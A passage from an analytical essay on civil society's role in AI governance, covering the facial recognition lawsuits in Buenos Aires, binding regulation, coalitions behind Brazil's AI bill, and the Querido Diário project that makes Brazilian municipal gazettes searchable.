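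But the case concerned one use of facial recognition by one city. Brodersen (2025) reported that similar systems were advancing in several provinces despite the suspension in the capital. A bill in the national congress would define an independent algorithmic audit for facial recognition systems and require clear information about how they work (Cámara de Diputados, 2025).

Amnesty International found that Buenos Aires had kept expanding its network of fixed and mobile cameras, drones and devices in patrol cars, and had refused to disclose their locations, citing public safety. Amnesty and local groups therefore used Google Street View to find the cameras around the National Congress, much as SHARE's volunteers had mapped cameras in Belgrade.

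Other authorities have also acquired facial recognition. The national security ministry bought a licence for Clearview AI, an American product. In 2026 the city's prosecution service, which is separate from the city government, sought to renew its own Clearview licence, according to a procurement document (Ministerio Público Fiscal, 2026). The city government has reportedly hired Clearview too. Abel presents the new supplier as more transparent than the old one. Amnesty International accuses Clearview of exploiting biometric data on a mass scale without sufficient legal grounds, and says the company has published no human rights impact assessment for its work in Argentina. Clearview did not reply to Amnesty's questions.

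The case also did little to reassure protesters. Amnesty International interviewed 21 people in Buenos Aires, including journalists, activists and pensioners, and some said they now went to fewer protests because they feared repression or identification. Amnesty sought out people with experience of protests, so the interviews show that surveillance deters some people but not how many.

### Binding law and its limits

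Several workshop participants considered legally binding regulation critical because companies can ignore guidelines that no one enforces. Kerley also suggests using rankings to encourage companies to publish their impact assessments, though rankings can only embarrass those they score, not force them to disclose data. She names the Global Index on Responsible AI, based in South Africa, as a new initiative that puts human rights and the global majority at its centre.

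The Buenos Aires case partly supports the participants' view. The city already had binding rules when the police loaded thousands of unauthorised names into the system. The law limited whom the police could look for, a resolution required them to destroy data they no longer needed, and a legislative commission was supposed to supervise. These rules did not prevent the abuse, but they gave the plaintiffs something to enforce in court, which would have been much harder with a voluntary promise to use the system responsibly.

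Legislators can also delay binding law. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those duties apply, people harmed by these systems will often have to rely on older laws, as ODIA did. This strengthens Kerley's case for using existing privacy and due process rules.

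Illinois's new law, by contrast, is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. This is the kind of binding duty the participants wanted, but it applies to the companies that build the most powerful models, so a police force that licenses a specialised face-matching program would need a different rule.

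Officials and private interests can also turn binding rules against the public. Brazilian officials have cited data protection to withhold public information, and Kerley notes that people serving kleptocrats have used data protection law to try to silence critical reporting. She recommends tailoring rules carefully. The most useful rule in Buenos Aires was narrow. It allowed the police to search only for people on a particular register or named in a court order, so an expert could compare two lists and count the violations. If the law had required only "proportionate" use, the city could have defended the 15,459 extra names as proportionate.

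## Giving affected people a say and building civic tools

ODIA and its allies went to court after Buenos Aires had already switched on its facial recognition system. Kerley wants the people a system will affect to have a say before anyone designs or buys it. She also wants developers and officials to treat those people's experience as expertise, and she criticises rules that can be met by holding a consultation, even if it changes nothing.

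The experts Kerley has in mind include ride-hailing drivers, who live with an app's decisions every day. The delivery worker who was penalised by a program for stopping at an accident could have told its designers that a stationary courier may be hurt. Giving that advice requires no knowledge of software, and acting on it is much cheaper before launch than after. Kerley adds that even when nobody can explain how a system works, the people it affects can tell decision-makers what it does to them.

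Participants said that some discussions of AI rules take place in forums that traditionally exclude civil society, such as trade negotiations. They said some governments were not interested in hearing from civil society organisations, and some "multistakeholder" consultations consisted of inviting a few academics with unrepresentative views. They also said that decision-makers overlooked what marginalised groups, such as African diaspora communities, already know about algorithmic harm. Sieber warns that governments may be tempted to use AI to avoid the messiness of public involvement altogether.

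These complaints persist. CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* (2026), part of a study by a global alliance of civil society groups, quotes a Kenyan organisation on "closed-door policymaking". Other groups cite travel costs, visa rules, the dominance of English and internet connections too poor for remote meetings, which can keep them out even when they are invited.

### Working with companies or refusing

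Some CSOs had grown wary of being used to make companies look legitimate, but a few participants wanted better ways to engage with companies, since companies make so many of the decisions. One had struggled to get into policy discussions at a multinational's distant headquarters. Kerley reports both views without choosing between them.

A CSO should decide whether to take part based on what it can still change. If engineers have not settled the design, the group may prevent a harm and learn things it could not learn from outside. If the company has already announced a launch date and wants the group's logo for a press release, the group gains little by attending. It can test the company's intentions by asking who will make the decision, whether the company will answer its advice in writing, and whether it may publish both the advice and the answer. It should also keep the right to criticise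 the product.

Refusing to advise a company also has drawbacks, because the group loses access and the company can look for a more agreeable adviser. Several groups that insist on the same terms are harder to replace than one.

OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in democratic decision-making offered the public only a limited say. OpenAI offered to fund ways for a representative group of people to discuss how AI should behave, but said it did not intend the results to bind the company, at least for the time being. The political scientist Henry Farrell points out in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* (2025) that the questions avoided matters central to OpenAI's profits, such as who decides when to release a new version. Farrell thinks many people who work on such projects are sincere, but their sincerity doesn't give participants any power over the company.

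### Getting a hearing

Gradual harms such as the loss of privacy rarely make news, so Kerley suggests linking them to events that do. Advocates have used celebrity data leaks and court cases to start broader conversations, and Kerley cites a report on the theft of the footballer Lionel Messi's personal data. The attention soon fades, so a group needs to have a specific demand ready.

Objections based on familiar principles last longer than objections to a contract's cost or irregularities. People with no opinion about algorithms may still believe that an official should be able to explain a refusal. Complaints about an expensive or irregular contract can also win support from people who don't care much about privacy, but those complaints no longer apply if the vendor cuts its price and wins a properly run tender, even though the surveillance continues.

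One participant advised activists to acknowledge that people find AI tools fun and that governments want efficiency. Campaigners who only say no are easy to dismiss, so Kerley recommends that they offer a positive agenda, build contacts with officials from different parties, and focus on whichever part of the problem they can act on at the time.

This is sensible advice for getting meetings, but it can narrow what a group feels able to say. Disha Verma of the Tech Global Institute, who works on AI in India, told CIVICUS that there is plenty of money for groups that work with AI providers or help to write guardrails, but that when researchers ask whether policing or welfare needs AI at all, "people cut you out". Kerley accepts that the right decision is sometimes not to use a system, so a positive agenda has to allow for that decision.

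### What allies contribute

Vidushi Marda says in the report that AI governance needs expertise that spans different fields, which "is not currently natural to civil society". Digital rights groups understand the technology but often lack members, political contacts or a large audience.

Many participants wanted unions more involved because they are politically powerful in Latin America and AI affects so much work. Unions can also raise AI in negotiations with employers, which a small digital rights group can't do. In Brazil, unions and social movements have pressed for a more democratic process on AI policy, according to the University of Essex's *Essex Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work*.

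Traditional human rights groups have relationships with government institutions and may be better placed to frame the policy agenda. Lawyers can turn a complaint into a case, and journalists can make it public. Participants found independent and specialist outlets more open to sober coverage than the mainstream media, though these outlets have smaller audiences. Academics supply research, teachers reach students, and racial justice groups know how discrimination works in their field. Kerley also mentions small businesses, which might support more open government purchasing.

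Digital rights groups can offer training in return, and some already run sessions in newsrooms and legal offices. For partners with little time, Kerley suggests small commitments such as a one-day protest. Groups can also divide up the international forums, since few have the resources to follow the UN, the OECD and the EU at once. The Buenos Aires lawsuit followed much of this advice, with CELS as a plaintiff and a state workers' union among the friends of the court.

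An early national AI bill in Brazil would have left the industry largely to regulate itself. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 51 academic and civil society organisations, ran petitions, lobbied legislators and submitted proposals for an alternative. The Senate held public hearings and in December 2024 approved a stronger bill, with impact assessments for high-risk systems and a right to contest important decisions, as CIVICUS's *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance* recounts.

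By then, pressure from technology companies and their political allies had weakened the text. It left content recommendation algorithms out of the high-risk category and dropped most references to freedom of expression. The bill was still not law in May 2026. Yasmin Curzi, a law professor, told CIVICUS that the relevant agencies are in Brasília, while civil society is in Rio, São Paulo and the northeast. Companies can afford to visit Brasília all the time. The coalition changed the bill's starting point but may not be strong enough to protect what it gained.

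CIVICUS also cites a coalition of 150 European groups that worked on the EU's AI Act and then had to defend it as EU institutions moved to weaken its safeguards. CIVICUS's claims of success call for some caution because it is describing the work of its own sector. *AI and Civil Society*, for example, counts the Brazilian campaign as a success, although the bill was not yet law and legislators could still weaken it.

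Few groups do this work. In a CIVICUS survey of its members, 17% of the 293 respondents said their organisations try to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI, while about a third said they would like to. The share across civil society could be even lower, because members who answer a survey about AI may be more interested in it than other groups.

### Deciding whether to build a tool

A group may be able to test a foreign company's product even if the company won't listen to it. Kerley suggests auditing source code, studying leaked data and "red-teaming", which means trying to make a system fail. For people without technical training, the Washington state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union offers a simpler tool, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, which helps them recognise when an AI system is in use.

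Some CSOs build AI for their own purposes. Hungary's Red Flags, for instance, searches public data for warning signs of corruption. Kerley wants groups to ask, before starting such a project, whether AI suits the task and whether they can complete the work. They should also consider whether they have relevant labelled data (examples that people have already sorted) to train the model, whether they have somewhere to store the results, and whom the tool could harm. One participant said that "not everything needs to be a dataset," and answering these questions may lead a group to drop the idea.

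Kerley recommends that a group hiring a developer set the same conditions she proposes for governments. The code should be open, auditable and able to work with other platforms, and the group should inspect the system's input data and results. Kerley presents these conditions as an ideal. A small CSO has even less bargaining power than a ministry, so it may do better to adopt a shared standard than to negotiate its own contract.

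A lack of money, data and language support rules out many projects. Only 13% of respondents to the CIVICUS survey said their organisations had experience developing their own AI tools. Respondents named lack of money and technical capacity as the major obstacles, followed by a lack of models suited to local languages and circumstances. A group that works in a less common language must do extra work even to adapt a commercial chatbot.

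Richer regions have a similar shortage. *Closing the expertise gap*, a study by the European AI & Society Fund and another funder, Civitates, finds that too few European organisations have the skills to scrutinise technology. It recommends long-term EU funding, partly from the fees and fines the EU collects under its law on online platforms.

### Querido Diário

Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities. Many publish their laws, contracts and staff decisions in an official gazette, typically a PDF of dense text. These gazettes are public, but there are too many for any one person to read.

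Querido Diário ("Dear Diary"), which Open Knowledge Brasil (OKBR) launched in 2021, brings these gazettes together. Volunteers write scrapers, which are programs that download the files from city websites. The project's software then extracts the text and makes it searchable. A journalist can search for a company's name across hundreds of cities on one web page. Other programs can run the same search, and the results include the number of matching files, a short excerpt, the date and the source, according to OKBR's *Public API*. The code is open, so other groups can reuse it.

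AI is useful because a keyword search misses a lot. Fernanda Campagnucci of OKBR explains in an essay for the National Endowment for Democracy that a gazette may identify a contractor by its full name, trademark, tax number or an abbreviation. Language models can help connect these. In 2024, Campagnucci imagined a resident asking who had won the contract to clean a river, and learning what each contractor was supposed to do and whether the city had paid for costly extensions. Sanders and Schneier write in *Rewiring Democracy* that by 2026 the project's software could classify text by theme.

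Much of the work is routine. When agencies change the format or location of their files, someone has to adapt the software. People must label examples by hand, and lawyers or policy specialists must check the labels and the results. Campagnucci writes that the experts' time may cost more than the technology, and that donors are reluctant to pay for it. Cloud services usually charge in dollars, which adds an exchange-rate risk. Campagnucci also considered general chatbots unsuitable where accuracy is crucial because they often made things up. The models have improved greatly since then, but reporters should still read the original gazette before accusing an official.

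The project covered 350 cities in June 2024, according to mySociety's *Empowering citizens* (2024), and Sanders and Schneier put the figure at 469 in spring 2026. Those cities contain a third of Brazil's population but make up fewer than one in ten of its municipalities, so coverage is concentrated in larger places. People in small towns are the most likely to miss out, and local journalism is often weak there too.

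Journalists have used Querido Diário for investigations. After floods in Rio Grande do Sul killed at least 160 people in 2024, The Intercept's Brazilian edition used it to show that a contractor responsible for maintaining flood defences had hired the chief inspector who used to assess its work. The tool uncovered a conflict of interest but did not prove that the conflict caused the disaster. Sanders and Schneier add that an official investigation attributed the flooding to natural causes, though it noted failures in floodgates, pumps and dikes. Brazil's finance ministry also uses the tool to monitor municipal publications, according to information OKBR provided for *Querido Diário*, an entry in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's registry.

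The same entry raises a privacy problem, because Querido Diário copies and distributes the personal data in gazettes, such as the names of civil servants on leave. OKBR replies that the law authorises this, that the information is already public, and that complaints should go to the body that first published it. That may be a good legal answer, but a name is much easier to find in a national search engine than in an old PDF. Kerley's advice that open data advocates should learn to think about privacy therefore applies to one of her own examples.

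OKBR's finances are a more immediate threat. Its staff has shrunk from 15 to eight, all part-time. It never received money directly from USAID, the American aid agency, but its director, Haydée Svab, told Sanders and Schneier that the agency's closure had left other donors with less to give. One response is Climate Diaries, a joint project with five other organisations. It uses the gazettes to track environmental decisions and charges subscribers for an AI search feature. Svab also says that AI coding tools allow fewer and less specialised developers to maintain the software. OKBR still needs money for servers and for experts to check the results.

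An earlier OKBR project, Serenata de Amor, began in 2016 and used machine learning to find suspicious expense claims by members of Congress, such as a $2,000 lunch. It became famous and inspired similar projects elsewhere, but its code has had no substantial update in about six years and its dashboard is offline. Finding irregularities was not enough, because officials could ignore them. The authorities did not respond to 80% of the project's reports, though public embarrassment persuaded some politicians to return money.

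Others are still taking up the idea behind Querido Diário. In September 2026, the Brazilian news agency Agência Tatu launched an AI tool that searches official gazettes for possible stories (Observatório da Imprensa, *Agência Tatu lança monitor que utiliza IA para transformar Diários Oficiais*, 2026).

### From rules for AI to uses of AI

Kerley's 2023 report links to Querido Diário only once, but the project has its own essay in Kerley, Miller and Campagnucci's *Leveraging AI for Democracy* (October 2024), a collection that grew out of another Forum workshop. In her opening essay, Kerley still calls for democratic rules, but she now concentrates on whether activists can use AI well enough to compete with autocrats and corrupt officials. Her examples include a chatbot that Belarus's opposition fielded as a "candidate" to mock an election that offered no real choice, and a tool that Kenyan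 protesters built to explain an unpopular tax bill.

The essay also advises particular caution with legal projects, where biased results can do serious damage. It adds that building a custom tool for a one-off job may take longer than doing the job by hand. Older and simpler methods are often good enough. For example, one participant's organisation had found corruption in procurement with graph algorithms, which analyse networks of connections.

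Kerley also writes that groups with programmers can build small tools or fine-tune an existing language model (train it further for a particular task). Others can collect the data that developers need, since a model trained on images with few women politicians may depict every candidate as a man. Partnerships can fill gaps in skills, but university researchers may work too slowly for a campaign, and companies may want to own the data.

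Kerley does not explore a drawback of the new emphasis. A watchdog that relies on a commercial model becomes a customer of a company it may need to criticise, and its work suffers if the company raises prices or withdraws the model.

Civil society also has less money than others in this field. In Carnegie's *AI and Democracy: Mapping the Intersections* (2026), George and Klaus distinguish projects led by policymakers, politicians, civil society and technology companies. They think projects led by policymakers and companies tend to have the resources to achieve larger effects faster, and they call the field "diverse, fragmented, and boutique". The study draws on interviews and desk research and doesn't measure the gap in resources. But the gap is easy to believe, given that OKBR has eight part-time employees and Google DeepMind has built a tool to help people find common ground. Civil society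 still has a role that better-funded groups can't easily fill, because a government has little reason to build a tool that catches its own officials.

### Deliberation and organised power

Farrell's complaint about OpenAI's experiments comes from a broader argument that he and Hahrie Han made in a 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that work on AI and democracy focuses too much on "mini-publics", in which randomly chosen citizens discuss a question politely, perhaps with AI summarising their views. Such a group can tell decision-makers what the public might think, but it can't commit anyone to anything and usually dissolves before anyone can hold it to account. Farrell and Han say real democracy depends on lasting groups with their own interests, which compete for power and learn to bargain because they will meet again.

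One example is an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but later had to share it with patients and donor families. The debate lasted ten years and left some people unhappy, but produced a compromise that most of those involved could accept. This is close to what Kerley means by participation, though few governments would spend ten years on a procurement decision.

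Farrell and Han do not discuss Kerley's report, but much of the report already meets their objection. Kerley wants unions involved because of their political strength, recommends lawsuits and coalitions, and tells activists to consider politicians' incentives, none of which assumes that a good argument will win on its merits.

Kerley says more about how allies can share knowledge than about how they can force a decision. She doesn't explain what a coalition should do when its members' interests conflict. A union might accept software that monitors workers in exchange for higher pay, while a privacy group would oppose it regardless of the pay. Kerley doesn't mention unions when she describes who attended the workshop, so the people with the most experience of such bargaining may not have attended.

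The 2024 collection is more open to this criticism. Kerley's essay does not mention unions, and Carl Miller's contribution is about technology for large-scale deliberation. But Miller recognises the problem, and argues that new deliberative tools need political innovations to make them meaningful.

Relying on organised power favours people who are already organised. Ride-hailing drivers can form a union, but benefit claimants whom a program wrongly flags for fraud may never meet one another, and refugees in a camp may be afraid to complain. Farrell and Han accept that citizens' panels can play a supporting role. For people without an organisation, a panel whose advice an agency must answer publicly would be better than waiting for a movement to form.
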